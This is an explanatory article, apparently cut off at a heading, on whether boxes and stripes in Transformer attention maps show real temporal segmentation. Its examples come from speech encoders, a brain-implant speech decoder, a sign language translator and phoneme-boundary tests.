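# Reading attention maps as evidence of temporal segmentation in sequence models

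## What an attention map shows, and what claims are built on it

An attention map is a table of the weights a Transformer uses to combine information from different positions in a sequence. Transformers are the neural networks behind most current language models and many speech recognisers, and the step that combines this information is called attention. Researchers usually display the table as a heatmap, a grid of lighter and darker cells. Some shapes in these grids, such as boxes, look like temporal segmentation, because the model seems to divide its input into stretches of time and treat each stretch as a unit. *Decoding the decoder* (Olak, Boccato and Ferrante, 2026), for example, reports such boxes in a network that turns recordings from a brain implant into text.

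The hope that people could read these maps dates from the first paper on the transformer, *Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017), which mentioned as a side benefit that self-attention "could yield more interpretable models". Speech is a good place to test this hope because people have marked where each sound starts and stops in many recordings. Whether a shape in a map means what it seems to mean depends on how the weights arise and how the rest of the network uses them.

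### Frames, layers and heads

A speech model receives its input as frames. Each frame is a vector (a list of numbers) that describes a short step of the recording, commonly 20 milliseconds. Whisper, OpenAI's speech recogniser, represents 30 seconds of audio at a time as 1,500 frames. *Homophone Disambiguation Reveals Patterns of Context Mixing in Speech Transformers* (Mohebbi, Chrupała and colleagues, 2023) uses French recordings in which a word lasted 369 milliseconds on average and covered 19 frames. A spoken word therefore spans several neighbouring rows or columns of a map. In a text model, each position is a token, which is a word or piece of a word, so a single cell can stand for a pair of words.

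The encoder passes the frames through a stack of layers. Each layer takes one vector per frame and outputs a new vector for each frame, called the frame's state at that layer. A decoder, if there is one, then produces the output token by token, using the encoder's final states and the tokens it has already produced. Some speech recognisers have no decoder and obtain the text directly from the encoder's states.

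Each layer runs several attention calculations, called heads, in parallel, and each head has its own map. The original Transformer had six encoder layers with one attention step each and six decoder layers with two, and every step had eight heads. One input therefore gives 48 maps in the encoder and 96 in the decoder. Anyone who prints a single map has picked it from a large set, and how they picked it matters.

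### The formula, and how to read a map

Each head computes

$$\mathrm{Attention}(Q,K,V)=\mathrm{softmax}\!\left(\frac{QK^{\top}}{\sqrt{d}}\right)V$$

where Q, K and V are matrices of queries, keys and values. The model obtains each of them by multiplying states by a matrix of learned numbers. Q has one row for every position that gathers information, and K and V have one row for every position it can gather from. The product QKᵀ holds the dot product of every query with every key, a score that is high when the two vectors are long and point the same way. The number d counts the entries in a query. If those entries and the entries of a key are independent, with mean 0 and variance 1, their dot product has variance d, and dividing by √d keeps the scores in a workable range. The softmax then raises e to the power of each score and divides by the total of the row. Every weight comes out between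 0 and 1, and each row sums to 1.

The attention map is this softmax matrix, before it is multiplied by V. Position i receives the weighted sum Σ_j α_ij v_j, where α_ij is the weight in row i and column j, and v_j is the value vector of position j. Saying that position i "attends to" position j means only that α_ij is large.

In self-attention, the rows and columns are positions of the same sequence, so the map is square. A row shows how much one frame draws from each frame in the sequence, while a column shows how much each frame draws from one particular frame. In cross-attention, the decoder supplies the queries and the encoder supplies the keys and values, so each row belongs to an output position and each column to an encoder frame. A reader can find the stretch of recording that a word drew on by following that word's row to the columns with the largest weights. In a decoder's self-attention,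 a causal mask stops each token from drawing on later tokens by setting their scores to minus infinity before the softmax, so everything above the map's diagonal is exactly zero. The original encoder has no causal mask.

Four patterns come up again and again. In the sketch below a # marks a cell with heavy weight.

```
diagonal       blocks         stripe         segment reuse
# . . . . .    # # # . . .    # . . . . .    # # # . . .
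. # . . . .    # # # . . .    # . . . . .    # # # . . .
. . # . . .    # # # . . .    # . . . . .    . . . # # #
. . . # . .    . . . # # #    # . . . . .    # # # . . .
. . . . # .    . . . # # #    # . . . . .
. . . . . #    . . . # # #    # . . . . .
```

In a diagonal pattern, each position attends mostly to itself or, if the line is shifted, to a position a fixed distance away. In a block, frames attend mainly to one another. A vertical stripe is a column with high weights in most rows. The last sketch shows a cross-attention map with four output tokens, three of which attend to the same frames, 1 to 3.

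Real maps are messier. In *From Balustrades to Pierre Vinken*, Mareček and Rosa (2019) printed all 96 encoder maps of their translation models for a small sample of sentences. In about two thirds of the heads, they found short vertical bars along the diagonal, where several consecutive subwords attend to the same subword. They called these bars balustrades and noticed that they often spanned a phrase. Typically, one or two heads attended to every copy of the same subword in the sentence. They could not name a pattern for about a fifth of the heads. Each head tended to behave the same way from sentence to sentence, which is some evidence that the patterns aren't accidents of one example.

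### A worked example with six frames

Suppose a recording has six frames with two features each. The first three frames are (2,0) and the last three are (0,2), like a steady vowel followed by a steady hiss. Let the queries and keys equal the features, so the example has no learned parameters.

Two frames of the same group have the score 2×2 + 0×0 = 4. Two frames of different groups have the score 2×0 + 0×2 = 0. Here d is 2, and dividing by √2 leaves 2.83 and 0. Since e to the power 2.83 is about 16.9 and e to the power 0 is 1, each row totals 3×16.9 + 3×1, or about 53.8. The weights are 16.9/53.8 = 0.315 within the group and 1/53.8 = 0.019 outside it:

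```
frames 1-3   0.315  0.315  0.315  0.019  0.019  0.019
frames 4-6   0.019  0.019  0.019  0.315  0.315  0.315
```

About 94% of the weight falls in two blocks, and the edge between them lies exactly where a listener would put the boundary. No learning was involved. The input changed abruptly, similar frames scored high with one another, and the softmax turned those high scores into large weights, so a block can come from the input alone.

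How crisp the boxes look also depends on the scale of the features. With features (1,0) and (0,1), the same calculation puts only 67% of the weight in the boxes, and with (4,0) and (0,4) it puts more than 99.99% there. Boxes may therefore sharpen from one layer to the next because the query and key vectors are longer, without any new grouping.

The example can be turned into a check by adding frames 7 to 9 with the same features as frames 1 to 3. The two vowel stretches then attend to each other across the hiss, and boxes appear far from the diagonal. Grouping by similarity joins like sounds wherever they occur, much as some of Mareček and Rosa's heads joined copies of a subword, whereas dividing the sequence into stretches of time would keep the two vowels apart. A map whose boxes stay on the diagonal even when sounds recur is somewhat better evidence of segmentation. It is not conclusive,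 because a model that also encodes position can favour nearby frames, which would remove the distant boxes even if the model used no units.

The causal mask itself can be an even simpler source of stripes. In a causally masked map of six positions where all permitted scores are equal, row 1 puts all its weight on column 1, row 2 splits its weight equally between columns 1 and 2, and so on down to row 6. Column 1 receives 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + 1/4 + 1/5 + 1/6 = 2.45 of a total weight of 6, or 41%, while column 6 receives about 3%.

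In trained language models the first column is often far heavier than that, which is called the attention sink. Kiya, Ohashi and colleagues (2026), in *It's Not RoPE that Creates Sinks*, looked for its cause. They measured the share of heads in which a position receives, on average, more than 0.3 of the attention of the positions that can attend to it. Changing the position code on the first token's key had little effect in most of their five models. They then tested the effect of the mask, which lets the first position attend only to itself, so that its output is its own value vector with nothing mixed in. When they forced the sixteenth token to attend only to itself, in text without the usual start marker, the sink share at that position rose from 0.001 to 0.74 in Llama-3.2-3B, a small language model from Meta. The rise was much weaker in Mistral-7B, from 0.04 to 0.15, and the special token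 that normally opens a text attracts attention for separate reasons. Still, a stripe at the start of a causally masked map is not evidence that the first stretch of input holds anything important. A stripe in an unmasked speech encoder would need a different explanation.

### What the map leaves out

If all six frames have the same value vector, say (1,1), the output for every row of the map is also (1,1), because the weights in a row sum to 1. The boxes are as sharp as before, but they have no effect on the output.

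Trained models come closer to this than one might expect. Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2020), in *Attention is Not Only a Weight*, measured the size of each weighted vector in BERT, a text encoder from Google. The tokens that separate one passage from the next received very large weights, but their transformed vectors were small, and the two largely cancelled. Direction matters too, since vectors that point opposite ways also cancel. Cunningham and Muça Cirone (2026), in *Contribution Weights*, therefore define the contribution of position j to the attention output o_i as

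$$c_{ij}=\alpha_{ij}\,\frac{\lVert \tilde v_j\rVert}{\lVert o_i\rVert}\,\cos(o_i,\tilde v_j)$$

where ṽ_j is the value vector after the head's output projection. In Llama-3.1-8B the attention weight alone accounted for 5.5% of the variance in contribution. Leaving out the first token, with its sink, raised the figure to 44.9%, and adding direction brought it to 83.4%. The first two figures are low considering that the attention weight is itself one of the three factors in the product. Contribution weights also did better in removal tests on four language models: deleting the tokens that ranked high by contribution hurt the predictions more than deleting the tokens that ranked high by attention. They describe what happens inside one attention step, though, and a large contribution there can still come to nothing later in the network.

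The map also omits the residual path, which adds a position's old state to whatever attention delivers. In *Incorporating Residual and Normalization Layers into Analysis of Masked Language Models*, Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2021) estimated how much of a BERT state after an attention step comes from other positions. The estimate was 97.1% using attention weights alone, 85.2% with the value vectors included, and 18.8% with the residual path and the rescaling that follows it also included. Maps redrawn with all these components were almost purely diagonal. Off-diagonal boxes in an ordinary map may therefore reflect small changes to states that mostly stay the same. These figures are for text and for one layer at a time, and small changes add up over a dozen layers.

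The feed-forward network follows attention and processes each position separately, so it cannot move information between positions. It can, however, amplify or suppress the information that attention brought in. The experiments in *Analyzing Feed-Forward Blocks in Transformers through the Lens of Attention Maps* (2023) confirm that these blocks change how much context ends up in a position's state.

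Attention maps don't show context mixing, which is their most awkward omission for questions about time. Once a layer has blended information between positions, the state at frame t carries content from other frames. The columns of a self-attention map stand for the frames as they entered the Transformer only in the first layer. In the sixth layer, column t stands for a state that five layers have mixed, and the columns of a cross-attention map stand for the encoder's final states. Weight on column t is therefore weight on whatever the network has stored at t, which need not be the sound at time t.

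How loose the tie becomes has to be measured. Choi, Yeo and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Supervised Speech Models Encode Phonetic Context via Position-dependent Orthogonal Subspaces*, examined speech encoders that learn from unlabelled audio. They found that a single frame from the middle of a phone (one speech sound) carries features of the previous and next phones as well as its own. In WavLM, Microsoft's model of this type, the features of the three phones lie in nearly perpendicular directions, which keeps them distinguishable. One direction, for example, encodes "the next phone is voiced". At the boundaries that human annotators had marked, a phone's features switched from the "next phone" directions to the "current phone" directions, so the states change in steps as the recording moves from sound to sound. States like these produced the boxes in the six-frame example. A box in a late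 layer may therefore result from a division already present in the states, and the attention step that displays the division did not necessarily create it.

In *Effective Context in Neural Speech Models*, Meng, Goldwater and Tang (2025) distinguished the context a model has available, which for most Transformers is the whole recording, from the context it uses. They measured the latter by cutting away the audio outside a window and recording how much the state in the middle changed, and by computing how strongly a tiny change in each input frame would alter that state. For HuBERT, another encoder that learns from unlabelled audio, they estimated the context in use at about two seconds on either side, in recordings that averaged 7.8 seconds. Within that range, influence fell steeply with distance from the central frame. It was much narrower in a late layer of an untrained network, so training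 widens it. On this evidence, column t in such an encoder still mainly reflects the audio at and around time t. But phones often last less than a tenth of a second, so influence from even a few frames on each side can blur a boundary between them.

### Four claims

A statement such as "the model segments its input" can mean several things, and they differ in strength:

1. The pattern is there.
2. The pattern matches boundaries in the data.
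3. The output depends on the pattern.
4. The pattern is a step in an identified computation.

To show that a pattern is present, a researcher needs a definition that others could apply, such as the share of attention weight inside boxes of a stated size. The researcher also needs a count over many inputs and all heads, because a single heatmap may not be typical.

To show that an attention map matches boundaries, a study needs boundaries from an independent source, such as human annotation or forced alignment, in which a separate tool assigns start and end times to the known words of a recording. It also needs a baseline for comparison. Mareček and Rosa provide a good example from text. They built phrase trees from the balustrades by a fixed rule, with no training on grammar, and compared them with a standard parser's trees. For English, the F1 score, which combines precision and recall,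 was about 33 out of 100. The same procedure scored 22 on a network with random weights, and a balanced tree that ignores the words scored 27. The maps therefore held some information about phrases, but the six-point lead over the balanced tree is modest. Speech studies also need a baseline of boxes computed directly from the similarity of the input frames, as the six-frame example shows. If those boxes match the phone boundaries equally well, the attention map's match is little evidence of what the model has learned.

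Showing that a model's output depends on part of its input requires an intervention, which means changing that part and observing the output. Mohebbi and colleagues used the French words *livre* and *livres*, which sound alike, so a speech recogniser needs a neighbouring word such as *le* or *les* to choose the spelling. Raw attention weights were nearly uniform and gave little indication of where the models got the answer. Replacing the article with silence in the audio considerably lowered the confidence of the encoder-only models but hardly affected Whisper. Whisper's confidence dropped when the researchers blanked out the written article among the tokens its decoder had already produced.

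That experiment tests whether the model depends on a stretch of input. To test whether it depends on an attention pattern, researchers have to change the attention itself, for example by flattening the weights, blocking attention across the edge of a box, or switching off a head. Kadem and Zheng (2026) review such experiments in *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention* and point out two ways they mislead. Setting a head's output to zero can put the model in a state that never occurs in normal use, so the damage may come from that unusual state. And if two heads do the same job, removing either one has little effect, so both look unnecessary.

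Claiming that a pattern is a step in an identified computation requires still more evidence. It takes an account of what produces the pattern, what information passes through it and which later parts use that information, and the account has to predict the results of new interventions on new inputs. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) argue in a position paper, *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, that researchers often slip from one level of claim to another here. They use the computer scientist Judea Pearl's ladder of causation, which has three rungs. Observation supports statements about association, such as that a pattern is present and matches boundaries. Intervention supports statements about the average effect of a change under the conditions tested. If removing a group of components alters the behaviour, that is an effect of that particular removal, and removing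 other groups might have had the same effect. The third rung concerns single cases, such as whether a different pattern would have led to a different output for a particular input. A network can process the same input twice, so researchers can answer this for any change they actually run. For changes that nobody has run, the answer depends on a model of how the parts work together.

### Explanation and mechanism

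Much of the confusion in this area comes from the words "explanation" and "mechanism". An explanation is an account of why the model produced a given output, and a mechanism is a part of the computation whose function has been identified. An explanation is plausible if it fits what people would expect, and faithful if it correctly describes what the output depends on. Kadem and Zheng stress that these two properties are independent. An attention map with a box around every spoken word is about as plausible as a map can be, but that doesn't make it more likely to be faithful.

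Attention weights are always part of the computation that produces the output, but that doesn't mean they explain it. In the six-frame example with equal value vectors, any other set of weights would have given the same result. The attention sink is less clear-cut. When Cunningham and Muça Cirone shrank the first token's value vector towards zero, the model's predictions became steadily worse, so the first position does something the predictions depend on. They think it cancels the small, unhelpful contributions of many other tokens, and there is some evidence for this. But it would be a mistake to treat the stripe as an explanation of a particular sentence and conclude that the first word was the most informative to the model.

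## A speech brain implant decoder whose attention forms boxes

The attention maps in Olak and colleagues' brain implant decoder look as if the encoder cuts each recording into short segments, which two decoders then use in different ways. The recordings come from a woman who can no longer speak intelligibly. Nobody knows exactly when she tried to say each word, so the boxes in the maps can't be checked against known boundaries.

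### The recordings and the network

The recordings come from *A high-performance speech neuroprosthesis* (Willett, Kunz and colleagues, 2023). The participant has amyotrophic lateral sclerosis (ALS), which gradually paralyses the muscles. She can still make sounds, but listeners cannot make out the words. In each trial a screen showed her a sentence, and after a go cue she tried to say it at her own pace, which averaged 62 words per minute. Over 24 days she attempted 12,100 sentences.

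Olak and colleagues used the 128 recording channels in area 6v, a part of the premotor cortex that carries a strong signal about speech movements. For every 20-millisecond bin, each channel supplies a count of nearby nerve-cell firings and the power of the high-frequency signal. A convolution, which computes each output from a short window of neighbouring bins, turns these into 80-millisecond frames. At the participant's pace, a word lasts about 12 frames, so an average test sentence of about six words lasts about 70 frames.

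The signals drift from day to day, so the network next applies a correction learned for each recording day. A six-layer encoder with eight heads per layer processes the corrected frames, and two decoders use its final states. One outputs phonemes, the distinct sounds of English. The other outputs words and is the decoder half of BART, a language model trained beforehand on written text. In an early training stage, the network also predicted acoustic features of the microphone recording, 14 numbers per time step that summarise the spectrum of the sound. The audio is unintelligible, but its envelope, its loudness over time, shows roughly when she started and stopped making sound.

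The phoneme error rate is the number of wrong, missing and extra phonemes divided by the length of the correct sequence. The best model reached 14.3%, compared with 17.4% for Olak and colleagues' baseline, a recurrent network that processes the frames in order and has no attention. Its word error rate was less impressive, at 25.6%, or 19.4% with an extra step that chose among candidate sentences. An earlier system with heavier language modelling had reached 5.77%.

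The good phoneme score shows that the encoder's states carry a lot of information about phonemes, but not whether the boxes contribute to those states. The gap between the Transformer and the recurrent baseline could come from their different encoders or from their different outputs, since the baseline predicts phonemes frame by frame, without conditioning each one on those before it. The daily correction matters at least as much, because the Transformer's phoneme error rate rose by 3.6 points without it.

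### From broad attention to boxes

The paper's main example is a trial with the sentence "for a man of his mass he was curiously short". In layer 1 of the encoder, attention spreads broadly over the recording. By layer 3, diagonals and small clusters appear. By layer 6, the clusters have often become short boxes with sharp edges, and the edges seem to fall near events in the envelope, such as onsets and offsets. Olak and colleagues take this to suggest that the encoder organises the trial into chunks that are local in time.

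Olak and colleagues report that the phoneme decoder tends to concentrate on one box at a time, attending to successive frames as it outputs successive phonemes. The word decoder usually spreads its weight over one dominant box or a few neighbouring ones. Both decoders thus show segment reuse, returning to the same stretches of the recording, though the phoneme decoder does so in finer steps. The phoneme decoder's attention often peaks slightly before the envelope does, while the word decoder's can peak after it. In a caption, the paper interprets this lag as a sign that the word decoder accumulates evidence over time.

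Each decoder also attends to its own earlier output. The phoneme decoder attends mostly to the last few phonemes, while the BART decoder's attention map is broadly triangular, which the paper calls consistent with the use of longer context. The triangular shape is weak evidence for this, because even uniform attention produces it under a causal mask.

Olak and colleagues call their observations qualitative and write that they "should not be interpreted as a definitive mechanistic account". *Don't Forget the Context*, a conference abstract that appears to describe the same work, goes further and reports "interpretable temporal chunking aligned with speech segments". The recordings come without the times of any speech segments, so they cannot support the claim of alignment.

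### How far the evidence goes

The evidence that boxes exist is fairly good. Olak and colleagues inspected all 880 validation trials by hand and report that similar patterns recur throughout. They also print the maps of the encoder and both decoders for 20 randomly chosen trials, and 15 random trials for each of four variants of the network trained with different combinations of targets. Choosing trials at random guards against picking the best-looking maps. They report that all 20 trials show the pattern. If more than about 14% of trials lacked boxes, a random sample of 20 would include at least one such trial more than 95% of the time.

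That calculation assumes that everyone would agree on what counts as a box. The paper gives no definition, no count of doubtful cases and no typical length. The length would be especially useful, because boxes of about 12 frames would suggest words, boxes of three or four frames single phonemes, and much longer ones phrases or bursts of effort.

Each encoder layer also has eight heads, and the paper does not say how the maps in its figures combine them. PyTorch's *MultiheadAttention*, the standard component that Olak and colleagues modified to extract the weights, returns the average over heads unless the user asks for separate maps. If they kept that setting, one head could produce the whole pattern. Suppose a recording has 70 frames, one head puts 80% of its weight inside a box of 12 frames, and the other seven heads attend equally to all frames. The average weight is then 0.021 for a cell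 inside the box and 0.013 for a cell outside. Many colour scales would show this difference as a clearly visible box, although seven of the eight heads have no boxes.

The match with speech was judged by eye. Envelopes have many onsets and offsets, and maps have many edges, so some will coincide by chance. If an envelope had one onset or offset every half second, and an edge counted as a match when it fell within 160 milliseconds of one, a randomly placed edge would match 64% of the time. The paper also calls the curve a "neural envelope" in one place and an "audio envelope" in another. An envelope computed from the brain signals would not be independent of the network's input.

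A quantitative comparison may still be possible without timings. Willett and colleagues faced the same problem when they asked how area 6v represents phonemes. For each phoneme, they computed the pattern of neural activity that most raised their own decoder's output for it. They then tested whether similarities among these patterns matched those among tongue and lip positions in a person who could speak. For consonants the correlation was 0.61, far above the values from 10,000 random reshufflings of the phoneme labels. They too were examining the inside of a decoder, but they compared what they found with independent data and measured what chance would produce.

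Another way forward is to record people who can still speak. *Online speech synthesis using a chronically implanted brain–computer interface* describes a man with ALS who could say six keywords intelligibly, so the researchers could align his brain signals with his voice. With such recordings, the edges of boxes in a decoder's attention could be compared with actual boundaries in the speech. However, the silence around each keyword makes its start and end easy to detect, so only boundaries inside a word would be much of a test.

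The study also lacks an untrained baseline, which matters because random networks can do well on measures of interpretability. *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (2025) scored how well short descriptions captured the features inside language models, and found similar scores for trained and randomised models. For attention maps, however, an untrained baseline may be too easy to beat. In *On the Surprising Effectiveness of Attention Transfer for Vision Transformers* (2024), a randomly initialised image model attended uniformly to its whole input. If the untrained speech encoder did the same, the comparison would show that training produced the boxes, but not whether it produced a segmentation or only made the network more sensitive to similarities already in the signal.

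### Reuse and lag

Segment reuse, where two decoders with different tasks attend to the same stretches of time, could arise simply because both decoders transcribe the same speech. The evidence for the word "man" and for its three phonemes lies in the same second of recording, so two competent decoders would attend to roughly the same frames even if the encoder had no segments.

For the boxes to count as units, their edges would have to limit the decoders' attention. One could measure how often a single output token's attention crosses the edge of a box, and compare that with how often it crosses the same edges shifted by a random amount of time. If the attention stops at the real edges but crosses the shifted ones, that favours segments. If it crosses both equally often, the decoders are just attending to roughly the right stretch of time.

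The difference between the decoders could have several causes too. A word covers more time than a phoneme, so its attention should be broader in any case. BART's training on text may also contribute, because Olak and colleagues left its first three layers unchanged from that training. They trained another version whose word decoder started from random weights, and it performed about as well, with a phoneme error rate of 14.2% and a word error rate of 25.8%. The paper does not include attention maps from that version, which would show whether the broad pattern appears without the text training.

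The encoder processes the whole trial before either decoder produces anything, so the lag between the decoders is not a delay in the network's processing. Context mixing could explain the lag without accumulation, since the encoder may store information about a word in the states near the word's end, where the word decoder then attends. The phoneme decoder's early peaks could occur because commands to the muscles precede the sound they produce.

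*Mapping Whisper Representations to Human ECoG Responses with Interpretable Time-Resolved Neural Encoding* (2026) uses attention to align a speech recogniser's states with recordings from the surface of the brain, and similarly cautions that the attention weights are not direct estimates of physiological delay. A direct test of accumulation would cut the recording off at successive points and track the probability each decoder assigns to the correct output. If the word decoder accumulates evidence, the probability of the correct word should rise as more of the word comes in, and keep rising after the phoneme decoder has settled on the first sounds.

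### Other sources of boxes

The six-frame example showed that similar frames can form boxes without any learning. Audio researchers have long used this fact. Foote (2000), in *Automatic audio segmentation using a measure of audio novelty*, found note boundaries and changes from verse to chorus without training, by comparing a recording with itself. An AudioLabs tutorial describes the procedure, which computes the similarity of every pair of frames, slides a small checkerboard pattern along the diagonal of the resulting grid, and marks a boundary wherever the pattern fits best, which happens where one block ends and another begins.

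Trained attention can behave in much the same way. The learned query and key matrices combine into one matrix, $W_QW_K^{\top}$. If it is close to a multiple of the identity, the attention score is a scaled measure of similarity. *Mimetic Initialization of Self-Attention Layers* (2023) found that the diagonal of this matrix is often noticeably positive in trained image models, which pushes the scores toward similarity. Nobody has reported the same measurement for the implant decoder. Foote's procedure would still provide a repeatable way to locate edges in the attention maps and a baseline of edges computed from the brain signals alone, both of which the study lacks.

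If the two sets of edges largely agreed, pauses would be an obvious candidate for what divides the signals. The participant spoke at well under half the pace of normal conversation and may have rested between words. Each trial also includes some time before the first word and perhaps after the last. Bursts of activity separated by rest would give boxes in a similarity grid and edges near the onsets and offsets of the envelope, which is what Olak and colleagues describe. One test would be to splice a short stretch of resting activity from the same day into the middle of a word. If the box splits in two, it follows the pause. Another test would be to look only at long stretches without a pause and see whether any edges remain.

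Smooth signals are a less obvious source of boxes. Neural activity changes gradually, so neighbouring frames resemble each other whatever the person is doing. *Value and choice as separable and stable representations in orbitofrontal cortex* points out that this smoothness alone can make representations at different times similar. A signal that drifted at a constant speed would produce an even band along the diagonal, but real signals speed up and slow down, and a slow stretch between two fast ones looks like a box.

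Neuroscientists test for this with surrogate data, artificial recordings that share some statistics with the real ones. *Neural ensemble dynamics in dorsal motor cortex during speech* used surrogates matched for smoothness to check whether rotating patterns of activity in people with paralysis were more than a by-product of simpler features. A simple way to make surrogates, which *Spatially Masked Regression Reveals Local and Distributed Predictability in Electrophysiological Recordings* (2026) applied to intracranial signals, is to scramble the phases of a signal's frequency components. This preserves the power spectrum, and therefore the smoothness, but destroys the timing of events. If the decoder's maps had equally long and sharp boxes for such surrogates, speech would not be needed to explain the boxes. The surrogates' similarity grid is also worth checking, because scrambled input is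 unlike anything in the network's training data.

The convolution is a less likely cause of the boxes. Its window covers five bins and moves four bins at a time, so if there is only one convolution, neighbouring frames share a single bin. Further convolutions would widen the overlap, but they would still link each frame only to its close neighbours, at the same strength throughout the recording. This produces a narrow band, which can blur the edges of a box but is unlikely to create them. Retraining with a different window and step would show whether the convolution causes the boxes, because their length in milliseconds should change if it does and stay the same if they reflect events in the signal.

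The acoustic training targets probably did not cause the boxes. Training a network to predict features of the sound could lead it to track when the sound starts and stops, which could give its boxes edges at those times. But Olak and colleagues found boxes in all four variants, regardless of the extra targets. The acoustic target also had only a thousandth of the weight given to phonemes in training, and the last stage dropped it altogether. Removing the target does not remove acoustic information from the input, however. According to *Better Representations, Better Speech BCIs*, acoustic features are what the speech motor cortex encodes most reliably, so a network trained on phonemes alone could still pick up the rhythm of the sound from the brain signals. And since all four variants learned from the same recordings, finding boxes in all of them does not distinguish learned segments from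 pauses or smoothness.

### Whether the output depends on the boxes

None of these tests would show that the decoders need the boxes, because that takes an intervention. One could force every frame in layer 6 to attend only to itself, which removes the boxes and leaves the rest of the network in place. If the phoneme error rate stayed near 14.3%, the boxes in that layer would be unnecessary. If it rose sharply, a control would still be needed, such as boxes of the same size with their edges moved to random times, to separate the effect of losing the segments from the effect of attention weights the network was not trained with.

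In *BrainWhisperer*, the same three researchers (Boccato, Olak and Ferrante, 2026) adapted Whisper to brain signals and allowed each frame in the early encoder layers to attend only to frames within a fixed distance. They report that this restriction improved performance, but give no figures. This design choice in a different network does not test the boxes, because a window that moves with each frame produces a diagonal band with no edges at particular moments in the recording. The result suggests that nearby context is enough for the early layers, which could be true with or without segments.

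### The model and the cortex

Even if all the tests came out well and the encoder did divide its input into words, that would not show that the cortex does the same. Olak and colleagues hope that attention maps can generate hypotheses about how neural evidence for speech is segmented, but they say that the patterns are not a definitive account of speech coding in the cortex. Because the network's input is brain activity, a map of the network is easy to mistake for a map of the brain.

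Half of each box lies above the diagonal, where a frame draws on later frames in the recording. The encoder can do this because it has the whole trial at once, whereas the participant's brain had no access to activity that hadn't happened yet. Glaser, Benjamin and colleagues (2020) argue in *Machine Learning for Neural Decoding* that a decoder's accuracy is not evidence that its internal steps resemble the brain's. They give the example of a powerful decoder that classifies images from activity in the retina. Its success would show that the retina carries the information, even though the retina's function is not to classify images.

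*Is neuroimaging measuring information in the brain?* makes a related distinction between information that an experimenter can extract and information that other brain areas use. The boxes are one step further from the brain, because they are in the decoder, which is the experimenter's tool. A claim about cortical segments would need evidence from the recordings themselves, such as abrupt shifts in area 6v activity at word boundaries whose times are known, in speech without pauses. Even that evidence would not show whether any other part of the brain uses the shifts.

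### A sign language translator with visible events

Researchers who study sign language have an advantage here, because anyone who knows the language can see in the video what the signer was doing. Železný, Straka and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring Pose-based Sign Language Translation*, trained a Transformer to translate American Sign Language into English from the positions of points on the signer's body, hands and face. In one clip, the cross-attention averaged over all heads and layers spiked at frames 46 to 48, where the video shows the sign SIGN.

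They also made saliency maps with integrated gradients, a method that moves the input step by step from all zeros to its real values and adds up how strongly the output responds to each frame. In a clip whose translation contains the word "signs", the high scores for that word clustered around frame 47. The scores also tended to run along a diagonal, with later words depending on later frames. This trend was absent before the network had learned from sign language. The study has a visible event, a second method and a baseline, all of which the implant study lacks. The evidence is still only a handful of examples, and Železný and colleagues chose well-translated clips for the gradient analysis.

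Their other spikes are harder to interpret. Almost every clip had one in its last few frames, regardless of what the signer was doing. One clip had heavy attention from frame 66 to frame 95, while the signer was holding still. Železný and colleagues suspect that the network uses these uninformative frames to store information about the whole sentence, as image models sometimes do with patches of background. They did not test this, and the gradient scores are slight evidence against it. Those scores refer to the original video frames, and some of the last frames scored high, which would be surprising if they only stored information from elsewhere. However, the high scores might also arise because replacing a still pose with zeros disturbs the storage.

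If storage is the right explanation, the same could happen in the implant decoder. A stretch that both decoders repeatedly attend to might be a pause where the encoder has stored information about the surrounding words. The maps would then show reuse of a segment that contains no speech.

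## Testing whether attention blocks match phoneme boundaries

With ordinary recorded speech, unlike the implant recordings, researchers can measure how well the boxes in an attention map line up with phonemes. In an early test, reported in *Understanding Self-Attention of Self-Supervised Audio Transformers*, Yang, Liu and Lee (2020) found that boxes from their models located phoneme boundaries better than standard acoustic features did, by 1.5 to 3.3 points on a 100-point scale. A simpler method that uses only the sound has since done better than the boxes, so the match is weak evidence that the models had learned to divide speech into phonemes.

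Yang and colleagues trained three versions of Mockingjay, a 12-layer encoder that learns from unlabelled audio by reconstructing short runs of blanked-out frames from the frames around them. The versions differed only in the length of these runs, which was 3, 6 or 9 frames.

### Global, vertical and diagonal heads

Yang and colleagues sorted the heads into three kinds, using three scores that they averaged over many recordings:

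- Globalness is the average entropy of a row. Entropy measures how evenly the weight is spread. It is zero if all the weight is on one frame and highest if every frame has the same weight.
- Verticality is the entropy of the average row, with the sign reversed. If most rows put their weight on the same few columns, the average row is concentrated and verticality is high.
- Diagonality is the average distance between the attending frame and the frames it attends to, as a fraction of the recording's length, again with the sign reversed. It is high when frames attend to their neighbours.

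The scores have different scales, so Yang and colleagues ranked all heads on each score and assigned each head to the kind for which it ranked highest.

An attention head can have a high diagonality score without forming blocks. If each frame in a three-frame block attends equally to all three, the average attention distance is 0.89 frames. If every frame instead attends equally to itself and its two neighbours, the average is 0.67. This second pattern is a smooth band with no edges, yet it scores higher than the blocks because its attention is closer to the diagonal.

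The diagonal heads in the three models included both types. The sharpest diagonals were always shifted to one side, and the shift was larger in models trained with longer gaps, perhaps because filling a longer gap requires attending to more distant frames. The model trained with 3-frame gaps had the most diagonal heads, while training with longer gaps produced more global heads.

Yang and colleagues added up the attention between each pair of phonemes and compared it with how often the pair occurs in the recordings. Many vertical heads attended to particular sounds more or less than those frequencies would predict. Some attended to silence whatever the attending frame contained, others attended to sounds such as "s" and "sh", and others attended little to silence. A vertical stripe in a speech encoder can therefore mark a type of sound rather than an important moment in the sentence.

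### From a map to a list of boundaries

For the boundary test, Yang and colleagues picked one head with clear boxes from each model by eye. They used recordings from TIMIT, a collection of read English sentences with phoneme boundaries that people marked by hand. The procedure has four steps:

1. Take each row of the attention map as a description of one frame. The row lists how much that frame attends to every frame in the recording.
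2. Compare every row with every other row, which gives a grid of similarities.
3. Mark a boundary wherever one group of similar rows ends and the next begins. Yang and colleagues adapted an existing algorithm for this and tuned a few of its settings on a small part of TIMIT's training recordings.
4. Compare the marks with TIMIT's boundaries, and count a mark as correct if it is within 20 milliseconds of one.

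In the six-frame example, the first three rows are identical, as are the last three, so the procedure would put a boundary between frames 3 and 4. In a smooth band, each row differs from the next by the same amount, so no boundary stands out. The procedure can therefore distinguish boxes from bands, which the diagonality score cannot do.

The baseline was the same procedure applied to MFCCs, short lists of numbers that each summarise the spectrum of one frame. Speech researchers have used MFCCs for decades, and computing them involves no learning.

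### The R-value

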